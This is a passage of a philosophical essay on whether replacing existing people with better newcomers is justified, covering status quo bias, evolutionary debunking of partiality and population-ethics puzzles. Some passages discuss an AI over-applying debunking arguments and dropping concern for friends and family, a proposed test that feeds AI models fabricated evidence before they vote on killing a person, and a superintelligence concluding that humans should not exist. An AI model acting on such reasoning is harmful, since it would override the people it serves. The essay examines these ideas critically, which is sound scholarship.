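Nebel calls this *object-affecting conservatism*. It requires no love, acquaintance or shared history, so it covers recluses and newborns. It also explains why a newcomer's greater happiness does not cancel Tom's loss. What Tom would lose is good *for him*, and nobody else's happiness can restore it to him.

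The fourth step is the most disputed, partly because it comes close to the view that only present people count. The philosopher Richard Chappell rejects that view but reaches a milder version of its conclusion. He distinguishes *person-directed* reasons, which concern a particular individual's interests, from *undirected* reasons to add good to the world. There is an undirected reason to pay for fertility treatment that leads to an extra happy child. There are both kinds of reason to provide a bed net that saves a living child from malaria, since it adds good to the world and serves that child's interests. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, leaves out person-directed reasons.

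In an online discussion, Chappell tentatively suggested that about half of the case for saving a life is undirected, though he thought anything from 0.2 to 0.8 was possible. Let *w* be the value of Tom's remaining life, *n* the value of the newcomer's life, and *c* the undirected share. The reason to save Tom has weight *w* and the reason to create the newcomer has weight *c* · *n*, so the reason to create the newcomer is stronger only if *n* is greater than *w*/*c*. The newcomer's life must therefore be more than twice as good as what Tom has left if *c* is 0.5, more than 1.25 times as good if *c* is 0.8, and more than five times as good if *c* is 0.2. Chappell's distinction gives every living person some priority over possible people, but this priority is limited because he also accepts that enough undirected reasons can add up to an overwhelming one.

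### The charge of status quo bias

People are known to have an irrational desire to keep things as they are, and critics suspect that conservatism about value merely turns this desire into a theory. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* rejects the view, but quotes Chappell calling it the best objection to utilitarianism he has ever encountered.

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, collect the psychological evidence. They define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and describe these experiments among others:

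- Experimenters gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group large Swiss chocolate bars, then let everyone trade. They had assigned the gifts at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked less. About 90% kept what they had.
- Subjects imagined inheriting money and chose among four investments. When the experimenters told some subjects that much of the money was already in one of the four, that option became much more popular, although switching would have cost almost nothing.
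- Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

Loss aversion may be part of the explanation. In another experiment, 72% of subjects chose a program that was certain to save 200 of 600 people over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the experimenters described the certain option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

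Applied to existing people, the objection is that we would feel strongly that Tom has a claim no newcomer could have, whether or not he has one. People grow attached to a mug within minutes, so we should expect them to feel this way about Tom. The feeling is therefore weak evidence for conservatism about value, which has little support apart from such feelings. If the objection succeeds, premise 3 becomes much easier to defend. Idealization could then remove Ruth's attachment without imposing impartiality on her, because it would only be correcting an error, as it does with Fred's belief about which box holds the diamond.

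The experiments support this only up to a point. Bostrom and Ord admit that each finding has other possible explanations, and they rely on a larger body of studies. They also concede that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case keeping them need not be irrational. Tom's case also differs because he would lose the rest of his life, whereas a mug loses nothing when its owner trades it away. We therefore cannot infer from an experiment on possessions whether people who object to Tom's loss are making a mistake.

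### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias in particular cases. Their main example is a safe technology that would raise human intelligence, which many people expect to have bad consequences overall. In the *reversal test*, we ask these people whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most will say no, which commits them to thinking that the present level is a *local optimum*, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. Unless these people can explain why it is, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

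There are sometimes good reasons to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably set the size of the human heart about right for the body. The United States might sensibly keep its units of measurement because of the cost of switching to metric, even if metric is better. Bostrom and Ord also consider appeals to risk and to the interests of people who already exist. They don't think any of these reasons is enough in the case of intelligence, and they offer a second test that takes all of them into account.

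The *double reversal test* has these steps:

1. A poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Should people take the therapy? Almost everyone would say yes.
2. Years later the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so people will become more intelligent than they were before the poison came. Should they add more poison to prevent this? Almost everyone would say no.
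3. If it would be bad to undo the gain, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

Keeping the status quo means keeping the current level of intelligence in the first step and not interfering in the second. Someone who opposes enhancement but gives the usual answers to both questions seems to have been defending whichever state of affairs looked like the default.

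The tests have limits, several of which Bostrom and Ord state themselves. They apply only to judgments about consequences, so they leave open whether some acts are wrong for other reasons. They also require a quantity that can vary continuously, and the simple test is less decisive about very large changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the tests are useful in even fewer cases, and that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof.

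### Reversing the replacement case

Ruth opposes replacing everyone with slightly better realizers of value, with slightly worse ones, or with beings whose lives are exactly as good. She would welcome a treatment that made existing people's lives better, so she doesn't regard the present quality of life as optimal, even though opposing both better and worse replacements makes her appear to. She objects to losing existing people, which happens in all three replacements but not in the treatment.

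That explanation meets the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord themselves allow that an enhancement drastic enough to turn someone into a different person might be bad for the original person. Replacement is the extreme case, because none of the original people are left to enjoy the improvement.

The double reversal test does not show that Ruth is biased either. Suppose that a poison is about to make everyone's life duller, and the only remedy is to replace all living people with newcomers who would live as well under the poison as people did before it. Ruth refuses, preferring that people live slightly duller lives. The test then cannot continue, because it applies only to someone who accepts the first intervention and then declines to reverse it. If someone else carried out the replacement and the poison later cleared, she would not want anyone to kill the newcomers, since their deaths would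 bring nobody back. Her two answers are consistent because in both cases she opposes killing the people who are there.

The simple test can expose a bias if we instead vary how quickly people are replaced. Birth and death already replace nearly everyone within about a century. Someone who opposes speeding this up for the sake of those now alive should welcome slowing it down by extending healthy life. Someone who opposes both has to explain why the present lifespan is best. Bostrom and Ord press this point against the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, which worried about much longer lives but said it would not wish for shorter ones. People who oppose both changes may be more attached to the way human life is currently arranged than to the people now alive.

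Cases where keeping people alive requires a change can distinguish attachment to existing people from a preference for leaving things alone. If a new virus threatened to kill everyone, the attachment would count in favor of a drastic program to stop it, while the preference for leaving things alone would count against it. The two favor the same choice in the replacement case only because the threat to people there comes from a proposed change.

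### When favoring what exists is rational

A critic could reply that Ruth still favors whoever happens to exist. She defends the present population now and would have defended the newcomers had they come first, which looks like status quo bias applied to people. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) accepts a description like this but denies that it settles whether the preference is justified. He defines status quo bias neutrally, as a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and then asks whether the tendency is always irrational.

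One objection to the preference for the status quo is that better-informed people would not have it. Nebel replies that in many of the experiments, no missing fact would have changed the subjects' choices. An idealization that removed all knowledge of the status quo would eliminate the preference only by stipulation, just as Firth eliminates particular interests by defining the ideal observer as having none.

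The other charge is that the preference is arbitrary, which is a more general form of premise 2. Nebel tests this charge on Derek Parfit's example of a man who minds pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would accept hours of agony next Tuesday to avoid five minutes of slight pain on another day. His preference is plainly arbitrary, and Parfit explains why: no fact about the two pains counts in favor of it. If "arbitrary" means this, anyone who calls attachment to existing people arbitrary must first show that nothing counts in favor of keeping them. Premise 2 then assumes that nothing does, which is what Cohen and Velleman deny.

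Nebel points out that a preference can seem arbitrary even when it relies on a perfectly natural distinction, as it would if a woman's greatest aim were to count negatively charged particles. This is a problem for a defender of the premise who wants to define arbitrariness without making assumptions about value. Such a defender might call a preference arbitrary if it depends on an unnatural distinction, like a wish to collect emeralds that are green if someone sees them before the year 3000 and blue if later. The distinction between what exists now and what doesn't is also no stranger than the one between oneself and others. If the word "now" were enough to rule out concern for "the people alive now", the word "my" would be enough to rule out concern for "my own future".

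Nebel does not claim that being the status quo is itself a reason. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right with no downside for anyone, and many people would say there is no reason to keep driving on the left. But in the biblical story of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, and we don't think the new children make up for the loss. If conservatism about value is true, we have a reason to preserve the first children, and a preference that responds to this reason is rational even though it favors what exists.

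The conclusion is conditional on conservatism, for which Nebel offers no new argument in this essay. Nebel also warns that people may use the principle to rationalize preferences they would have had anyway. So the experiments still give us reason to distrust a bare intuition that existing things deserve to stay. They do less to weaken the argument from a person's own good, which starts from the claim that death is bad for the person who dies and doesn't treat existence as a merit.

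### The dispute over human enhancement

In 2013, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu began an exchange that helps to separate the attachments Cohen conflated. They concluded that his view does not support a general objection to human enhancement. They also suspected that conservatism about value was a form of status quo bias, and Cohen's reply did not fully persuade them otherwise. They considered this worry more serious for particular value than for personal value.

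They illustrate the difference with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose that, long after finishing the statue, he could have destroyed it and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Most of us would want to keep *David*. Now suppose he has just finished *Eve* and immediately thinks of a better statue, which he can make only by destroying *Eve*. The case for keeping *Eve* seems much weaker, although both statues exist. They conclude that most of our reluctance to destroy *David* comes from its long history with its admirers.

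Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, makes a related point in defense of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. A consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value, which would make the old statue worth more than it seemed.

Present people have a history that newcomers would lack, so appealing to history is another way to deny premise 1. But the case against replacing a person doesn't depend on history in the way that the case against replacing a statue does. Few people would accept replacing an hour-old baby with a healthier one on the grounds that nobody had yet had time to grow fond of her. Since the baby has almost no past and would lose her future, her case fits Nebel's explanation better than Hurka's or Kolodny's, and it suggests that statues are a poor guide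 to persons.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also distinguish replacing something from improving it. In one of their examples, Charles's pathological envy is straining his marriage to Charlotte. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. Charlotte can hope that Charles will change and still be loyal to him, but it would be disloyal to hope to exchange him for a less envious man. In another example, a man takes drugs that add thirty years to his life and stop him from aging, which conserves an existing person. In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher goes further and argues that enhancement may be essential for preserving our present values. Conservatism about value can therefore accept much of what makes the newcomers attractive, as long as existing people are the ones who become happier, kinder or more capable.

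In their 2016 article, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu replaced Cohen's principle with partiality for humanity. They think a rescuer who can save either a human or a benevolent extraterrestrial from a fire, but not both, may choose the human. In their view, humanity may also, at least up to a point, save itself rather than an alien civilization of greater objective value, and may refuse to make way for superior "post-humans". But they regard this partiality as weaker than the respect owed to any person, human or not, and in the fire case it is only a tie-breaker. In the replacement case, partiality and respect both favor the living, because the living are already persons, whereas the newcomers do not yet exist and cannot be harmed if nobody creates them.

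### Which attachments the charge reaches

The charge of bias is most convincing against attachments to a type or an arrangement, such as the human species in its present form, the present human lifespan, or a human nature that includes envy. People would probably have defended a different arrangement just as firmly if they had grown up with it, and they often cannot explain why the existing one should be best. Valuing a particular thing is open to the same charge when the only argument for keeping it is that it is valuable and already exists. A concern for strangers that rested only on this argument could well fade in someone who understood the experiments.

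The charge of status quo bias applies much less to Ruth's love for Tom. She isn't judging that the world is better with him in it than with some other child, so she cannot be making the error that the reversal tests are meant to detect. An accident determined whom she loves, just as it determined which mugs the students grew fond of, but Bostrom and Ord allow that even the students' fondness may not be irrational. The charge also doesn't apply to concern for a stranger's own good. Someone who wants the recluse to live because death would deprive him of years he would enjoy is responding to a fact about him. They would still have that reason if saving him required changing every existing arrangement.

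Bias may still affect how strong these concerns are. Because of loss aversion, someone with a good reason to keep existing people could easily overestimate how strong that reason is. Correcting for this might reduce *a* without bringing it to zero. Whether replacement was justified would then depend on how much better the newcomers were. To remove the attachment completely, a defender of premise 2 needs a different argument, perhaps one based on why natural selection made people partial.

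## Whether the evolutionary origin of the attachment discredits it

Ruth loves Tom partly because she descends from a long line of parents who looked after their own children. A *debunking argument* is an argument that a belief or value has lost its authority because of how it came about. If such an argument worked against attachment to existing people, it would support premise 2 of the replacement argument, which experiments on status quo bias could not do. It would also support premise 3, because people idealized to have full information would know where their attachments came from.

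### How a debunking argument works

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the idea with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

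Applied to partiality, the argument has these steps:

1. Natural selection is a large part of the reason why people care specially about their kin and their group.
2. Selection favored this concern because it helped our ancestors leave descendants, and would have favored it whether or not kin and group were especially worth caring about.
3. Our feeling that they are especially worth caring about is therefore no evidence that they are.
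4. Unless we have other evidence, we should stop treating the feeling as an authority.

This does not show that partiality is a mistake. The discovery about the pill is what philosophers call an *undercutting defeater*, which removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. But undercutting could still settle the question for Ruth. If evolution undercut only her judgment about Tom, then only the rival principle of always preferring the better outcome would still have support.

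Much therefore depends on whether the principle has a better origin. Some debunking arguments are *global* and cast doubt on every moral value, including those that favor replacement. A defender of the replacement argument needs a *local* one, which discredits partiality but not other moral values.

### The exemption for impartial benevolence

In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution casts doubt on some ethical beliefs but not others. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it rational both to pursue one's own good and to promote everyone's good impartially, but he could not say which should take priority when they conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution gives us a reason to favor impartiality. Natural selection explains why people look after themselves and their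 relatives, but it would have worked against ancestors who made sacrifices for strangers. They infer that impartial benevolence is more likely to be a truth we grasp by reason.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, defend the argument against several critics. They expect evolution to produce concern for oneself, one's kin, one's partners in cooperation and the other members of a small group, typically no more than 200 people. Roger Crisp objected that this is not egoism. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers needed to make up for the loss of his own genes, and an egoist would not do that. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that looking after oneself usually helps one's genes, whereas making sacrifices for strangers usually does not. Crisp's objection might help to defend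 people's wish to go on living, but it does not help to defend Ruth's love, because everyone in this debate expects selection to produce devotion to one's children.

Brad Hooker looked for a common moral principle that evolution does not explain. He suggested the principle that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative before a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that impartial benevolence already implies this. If the principle also put the old relative ahead of a stranger who would benefit even more, they would suspect another source of bias, since people learn their morality from parents and elders, who gain from such favoritism.

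One of Parfit's cases resembles replacement. After a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who has longer to live. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that, from an impartial standpoint, the stranger has the stronger claim because she has more years left, and that Parfit can oppose this only with the kind of intuition they have tried to debunk. They still call their argument against egoism "persuasive but not decisive". The stranger also already exists and has a life to lose, so someone could agree with them about the shipwreck and still reject replacement.

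Guy Kahane's "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014) argues that the exemption defeats itself. Impartial benevolence requires people to promote everyone's good equally but does not specify what is good for anyone, so utilitarians also rely on other convictions, such as the conviction that suffering is bad. Selection explains our aversion to pain at least as easily as it explains love for our children. If an evolutionary origin discredits the love, it discredits the conviction about suffering too. If we can keep that conviction because it still seems plainly true on reflection, we might be able to keep partiality for the same reason.

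Kahane's dilemma is a serious problem for the replacement argument. A debunker thinks that *a*, the weight of the attachment, should be zero because the attachment evolved, but that *V*, everything else that people value, should stay as it was. But *V* includes friendship, play, beauty and curiosity, which also have evolutionary histories. A utilitarian could say that we know directly, by feeling them, that agony is bad and joy is good. That would justify seeking pleasure and avoiding pain, but not much else. The newcomers were supposed to love, create, learn and play more fully than we do, and someone who valued only pleasure and the absence of pain would have no reason to prefer them to very simple minds in constant bliss.

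The exemption also seems to cover some concern for existing people. On Singer and de Lazari-Radek's account, selection would not have made our ancestors care about a recluse on another continent, so an evolutionary origin is no objection to wanting, for his own sake, that he live. A debunker could answer that selection still explains why we care more about him than about possible people, since nobody's ancestors could cooperate with people who did not exist. Selection may well be why most of us feel little for possible people, but Nebel's argument from the recluse's own good, whether or not it succeeds, does not depend on how we feel about them.

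### The tribal roots of favoring humans

Many people would protect a stranger simply because he is human. In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet (2022) argues against the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of other animals. He traces this belief to tribalism, an evolved tendency to favor members of one's own group.

People will favor almost any group they belong to. In a 1973 experiment by Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel, participants who knew they had been sorted at random still favored their own group when handing out money. They cared more about outdoing the other group than about how much their own group received. People also seem to think of animals as outsiders. When Tendayi Viki and colleagues (2006) gave British participants a list of names and a list of words, the participants connected animal words such as "pet" and "wild" with French names more often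 than with English ones.

Jaquet gives two reasons for distrusting beliefs that come from tribalism. The first is the usual evolutionary one, that evolution is not a reliable guide to morality. The second is that these beliefs have a bad record, which should worry even people who think evolution is a good moral guide. Racism, for example, also appears to come from tribalism. In one field experiment, applicants with typically white names received 50% more interview invitations than equally good applicants with black-sounding names.

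Kahane warned in 2011 that anyone who debunks an opponent's belief should first check that their own belief does not have a similar origin. Jaquet replies that we have much better evidence that tribalism evolved than that our whole moral sense did. Moral thinking may just be a use of general intelligence, which can discover truths that were of no use to our ancestors. He borrows the philosopher Michael Huemer's analogy that eyesight was useful for seeing things on Earth but also lets us see the stars.

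If Jaquet is right, people would have to give the interests of an alien or a conscious machine the same weight as similar human interests. They would still not have to accept replacement, because the recluse's interest in living would keep its full weight. If Nebel is right, newcomers who do not exist yet have no competing interest in being created.

The objection about a bad record also largely doesn't apply to Ruth's love for Tom. Jaquet attributes special concern for family and friends to kin altruism and reciprocal altruism, which are different mechanisms from tribalism. But he adds that these mechanisms evolved too, so the moral beliefs they produce might be unjustified.

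### When values depend on attitudes

All these arguments assume that there is a truth about value that selection could have missed. Sharon Street questioned this in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She argued that if facts about value were independent of our attitudes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for selection to have led us to them, and concluded that they are not independent. On her view, a form of *constructivism*, moral facts are whatever results from applying a certain procedure to people's actual moral attitudes.

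On this view, the attachment's origin does much less to discredit it. Dale and Saad compare the case to etiquette. Nobody could debunk the rules of etiquette by explaining where they came from, because people's attitudes determine what the rules are. If our attitudes had been different, we would simply have had different rules.

CEV asks what people would want, so its defenders could adopt Street's view that values depend on attitudes. But Dale and Saad doubt that this view fully protects them from debunking. The truth of the view is not itself supposed to depend on anyone's attitudes, so a debunker can ask whether evolution distorted our judgment about it.

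Learning where an attitude came from can also change it. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that the moral facts are whatever people's moral views would settle into after reflection with full information, and that certain evolutionary facts would lead her to give up her belief during that reflection. Those facts would then be evidence against her belief, even though the moral truth would not be independent of people's views. The same could happen to Ruth, but only if learning about evolution would change her mind.

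Dale and Saad describe several ways debunking arguments could enter an idealization of human preferences. People might want an AI to consider such arguments. They might also want it to use the best available evidence, which could include evidence about the origins of values, or to defer to experts who recommend dropping certain values. In each case, the argument affects the result because people want it to, so the procedure could reveal something about Ruth's values without imposing anything on her.

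More worryingly, if beliefs about in-groups and out-groups had thoroughly shaped some people's preferences, designers might exclude those people's preferences entirely. If they counted loyalty to existing humans as such a belief, they would remove the people most attached to one another from the extrapolation base before the extrapolation began. This would impose impartiality much as Firth's definition of the ideal observer does.

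Dale and Saad also worry that an AI could take debunking too far. Its developers might train it to accept plausible local arguments, such as Jaquet's argument against speciesism. The AI might then reject other beliefs with tribal roots, including "warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family". But de Lazari-Radek and Singer would consider at least some of this reasoning sound, and Jaquet is open to it. Developers would have to decide whether partiality is justified before they could tell whether such a system had gone wrong.

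Given this uncertainty, Dale and Saad want AI systems to err on the side of changing their values too little, because a system that is slow to accept a good argument can still accept it later, while accepting a bad one could lead to catastrophe. They propose testing a panel of AI models with different moral outlooks by giving it fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected to moral truth. The panel would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The models would not know that the person was hypothetical, and only a unanimous vote would count as a decision to kill. The same caution seems right for replacing the existing population, since nobody could bring those people back if the argument for replacement turned out to be wrong.

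### Williams's aliens

Bernard Williams (2008), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends favoring humans without claiming that they matter more in any absolute sense, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. He argues that humans are more important to us, and that this needs no deeper justification. If we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are. Critics think rationality or self-awareness would be a better reason to help than being human. Williams replies that if those features matter only because we value them, being human can matter in the same way, since we value it too.

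Williams ends with a series of stories about aliens. If they come to destroy us, we defend ourselves, and the ethics are easy. The harder case is aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They would painlessly remove our prejudices, along with some of our culture, because they have found that these cause instability. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to side with them.

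The aliens might also conclude that our prejudices are incurable, and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams does not say that believers in universal principles would have to agree, but he does not see how they could be sure that any reluctance to agree was not another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

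Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes Singer as saying in 2009, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer said we should reject the tribal instinct to side with our species if a fair and well-informed judge saw removing us as the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, though he thought this scenario far-fetched.

The word "tribal" suggests a debunking argument, but such an argument has little to target in Williams's view. He never claims that humans matter more from a neutral standpoint, so there is no such belief for an evolutionary explanation to undercut. Singer's answer works only if there is a right side independent of anyone's loyalties, which Williams denies.

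Another critic, Julian Savulescu, thought people could resist such aliens out of self-interest, just as a soldier might have most reason to desert even if morality required him to fight. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether a universal morality could justify resistance. The objection matters less if we are idealizing what people want, because that includes their wish to survive, whether or not it is a moral wish.

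Williams's loyalty is to the human species, which seems to allow replacing everyone now alive with better humans. A thought experiment of Savulescu's suggests that people may care about particular individuals instead. He imagines discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably would not mind much, and he concludes that species membership does not really matter to us. Grau replies that our everyday concept of humanity, unlike the biologist's, would include the silicon half. But perhaps we would not mind because they would still be the same neighbors and friends as before. That would also be a reason not to replace them, even with members of our own species.

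### Hardwired preferences and the wish to exist

The forum author who would not trade family members for better people describes this preference as hardwired by biology. One commenter replied that people are hardwired for other things too. This commenter has an innate preference for defeating and hurting anyone who vigorously opposes them, and works hard to set it aside. Another participant thought the analogy was bad because some evolved drives sabotage our other preferences in the modern world, while we can keep others without that harm. A defender of the analogy replied that favoring humans does have a downside, because a world full of humans might leave no room for sentient AIs and the happiness and variety they could add.

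Both sides assumed that a drive's being innate does not settle whether to keep it, and that people also have to decide whether they endorse it. Another commenter guessed that most humans would accept some kind of successionism after reflection, which is a prediction about what they would endorse. Learning about evolution could influence that decision, but mostly for people who already have doubts. A man who is ashamed of his jealousy may find it easier to dismiss once he learns that it helped his ancestors spread their genes. But Ruth can learn the same about her love for Tom without wanting to spread her genes instead.

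The origin of successionism might cast doubt on it too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a forum post, suggests that people find the risks of AI painful to think about. Ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve that pain, so we should expect them to spread. Even if this is right, it only gives us a reason to distrust belief in successionism, as evolution might give us a reason to distrust partiality, and the arguments for replacement could still be good.

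The philosopher Thomas Metzinger extends the suspicion to the wish to go on existing. His essay "Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism" (2017) imagines a compassionate superintelligence that concludes it would be better if humans did not exist. In his scenario, humans cannot see this themselves because evolution has given them an *existence bias*, a deep craving to continue. Williams had made a similar point in criticizing the ideal observer. He thought that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both objected that the observer should also take the world's happiness into account.

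The existence bias may involve a factual mistake, since perhaps the craving makes people overestimate how good their lives are. Full information would then correct them, and the future that keeps existing people would look worse. But this supports replacement only if the newcomers would suffer much less than we do. Otherwise, the superintelligence would have no more reason to create newcomers than to keep us, and would prefer an empty world.

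On the other hand, people might judge their lives accurately and still want to live more than the facts seem to warrant, and it is less clear why that should count as a bias. We have reason to doubt a belief if we learn that its cause had nothing to do with the truth, but this reason doesn't apply to a wish to live, or a wish that Tom should live, because wishes aren't supposed to be true in the way beliefs are. Someone like Judith, who already wants to be impartial, may lose such a wish when she learns where it came from. Ruth has no such reason to give it up. If she also believes that Tom is objectively more important than other children, she should probably drop that belief, but she can still love him as much as before.

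The debunking argument therefore works best against an attachment that selection explains and that includes a belief about what is objectively important. Selection explains Ruth's love, but her love need not include such a belief. Velleman's view that every person has a dignity beyond price is such a belief, but selection is unlikely to have led us to apply it to distant strangers. The best target is the belief that humans matter more than any other beings from every point of view. Someone could give up that belief and still think that nobody should replace the people now alive.

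## Whether concern for people who exist now is consistent over time

A concern can have good reasons behind it and still lead people to make plans that they later refuse to carry out. An idealization would have to resolve this conflict, since nobody can both carry out a plan and refuse to. Premise 3 of the replacement argument could therefore be true even if attachment to existing people is not arbitrary, because reflection might remove the attachment for being inconsistent over time.

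Concern for existing people may be inconsistent over time because the group it refers to changes. New people come into existence every day, and nobody could have been attached to them as existing people the day before.

### Three views about who counts

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, describes three theories on which only some people's well-being matters when we compare outcomes:

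- *Presentism* counts only people who exist at the time of the choice.
- *Necessitarianism* counts only people who will exist whatever we choose.
- *Actualism* counts only people who exist or will in fact exist.

Presentism and necessitarianism reject replacement, because existing people count and the newcomers do not. Actualism gives no stable answer. If the agent goes ahead, the newcomers are actual people, and their better lives may outweigh what existing people lose. If the agent refuses, the newcomers never exist and only the loss counts. Either choice can therefore be the better one simply because the agent made it.

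Greaves offers a counterexample to each theory. Suppose we must choose between a future of blissful lives and a future of hellish ones, and nobody who would live in either has been born yet. Presentism ranks them as equally good. If the choice is between blissful lives and mediocre ones, actualism ranks the mediocre future higher if it is the one that will happen. Under necessitarianism, adding an irrelevant option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose Ben would be far better off in one outcome than in another. His well-being counts when those are the only options, but not when there is also an option in which he never exists.

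Presentism has few serious defenders, if any, but the other two theories have attracted well-known philosophers. Peter Singer has discussed necessitarianism sympathetically, and the logician W. V. Quine held that only actual people's interests matter.

These counterexamples are weaker against attachment, because people who have it can value other things too. In the notation of the replacement argument, *V* can include the well-being of everyone who will ever live, which makes hell worse than bliss, and the attachment adds extra weight for people alive now. But the attachment still refers to "now", which is enough to make a person's values on one day conflict with their values on the next.

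### Ann and Ben

On day one only Ann exists. An agent can create Ben, which makes Ann slightly worse off, and can later take 10 units of well-being from Ben to give Ann 1.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never creates Ben | 50 | – |
| The agent creates Ben and takes nothing | 49.5 | 50 |
| The agent creates Ben and takes 10 units | 50.5 | 40 |

On day one, a presentist counts only Ann and approves the plan to create Ben and take from him. On day two Ben exists, so the presentist counts him too and refuses to make the transfer, because it would lower the total from 99.5 to 90.5. Ann ends up with 49.5, less than the 50 she would have had without Ben. A presentist who foresees the refusal will not create Ben, but then Ann gets 50 when 50.5 was possible. Necessitarianism leads to the same reversal, because Ben's existence depends on the day-one choice but not on the day-two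 choice.

In *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Gustafsson (2024) uses a similar case against actualism. Alice has 3 units if Bob never exists. Anyone who creates Bob can then give Alice 2 and Bob 5, or Alice 4 and Bob 1. A utilitarian who counts only actual people would choose 2 and 5 once Bob existed. Foreseeing this, they don't create him, so Alice, the only person their theory then counts, gets 3 when she could have had 4. If they instead ignore the forecast and create Bob, planning to give Alice 4, they will switch to 2 and 5 once he exists, and Alice will end up with 2. The same case is a problem for presentism if Alice is already alive at the start.

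Giving existing people extra weight can cause the same conflict, even if everyone else still counts. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, calls a related view *Soft Comparativism*. It counts everyone's well-being but gives more weight to people who exist in both outcomes being compared. He finds problems in it but thinks it has an advantage over theories that give everyone the same weight.

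Suppose existing people count *k* times as much as people who do not exist yet, and a transfer would take *L* from Ben to give Ann *g*. On day one the agent approves the transfer if *k* · *g* is greater than *L*. On day two both people have the same weight, so the agent approves only if *g* is greater than *L*. The verdicts conflict whenever *L* lies between *g* and *k* · *g*. In the original example, this happens only if *k* is above 10. If *k* is 2, the agent would still approve on day one of taking 1.5 units from Ben to give Ann 1, and reject it on day two. A smaller preference for existing people leads to fewer conflicts, but only equal weight avoids them entirely.

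### A closed list

On day one, the presentist has a reason to constrain their own choices on day two. One way is to replace "people who exist now" with a fixed list of names. If the list contains only Ann, the presentist will still be willing to take 10 units from Ben on day two and will carry out the plan.

The same could happen on a larger scale. A machine might start with a list of everyone alive on a certain date and protect those people forever. This policy is consistent over time and rules out replacing anyone on the list, but it allows replacing anyone born later, however long they live and however many people love them. After a century or so, the machine would be protecting almost nobody unless it also prevented people on the list from dying of old age.

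Suppose Ruth has another baby the day after the list closes. The machine protects Tom but would exchange the baby for a better one. Ruth would presumably want the list reopened, and another parent would want the same the next day. The list satisfies what people wanted on the day it closed, and there is no obvious reason to prefer that to what they would want a day later.

CEV also starts from the people living at a particular time, but they could still want the machine to protect everyone born afterwards.

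### Protecting anyone once born

Someone attached to existing people could instead adopt a rule that covers each person from birth. The narrow form of this rule forbids killing a living person to make room for a better one. A broader form, which would settle the case of Ann and Ben, gives equal weight to the interests everyone has from birth onward, even in plans made before they are born.

A day-one agent with the broader rule knows that Ben will matter on day two, so it never plans to take 10 units from him. Its plan won't need to be reversed later, so there is no reason to bind anyone to it in advance. Even Firth's ideal observer could accept such a rule.

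The rule also helps with a different kind of inconsistency. Arrhenius considers a view that compares two outcomes only by the well-being of people who exist in both. Take three possible outcomes:

- In *A*, Ann has 2 and Ben has 1.
- In *B*, Ben has 2 and Cal has 1.
- In *C*, Cal has 2 and Ann has 1.

*B* is better than *A* because it is better for Ben, *C* is better than *B* because it is better for Cal, and *A* is better than *C* because it is better for Ann, so the ranking is circular.

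A trader could exploit a similar circle. In the example from *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, someone gives a new person's happiness a tenth of its normal weight. They move for free from a world without Alice to one where she exists, then pay 1 unit to move to a world where she is very happy. They then accept 0.5 units to return to the world without her, which leaves them where they started but with half a unit less.

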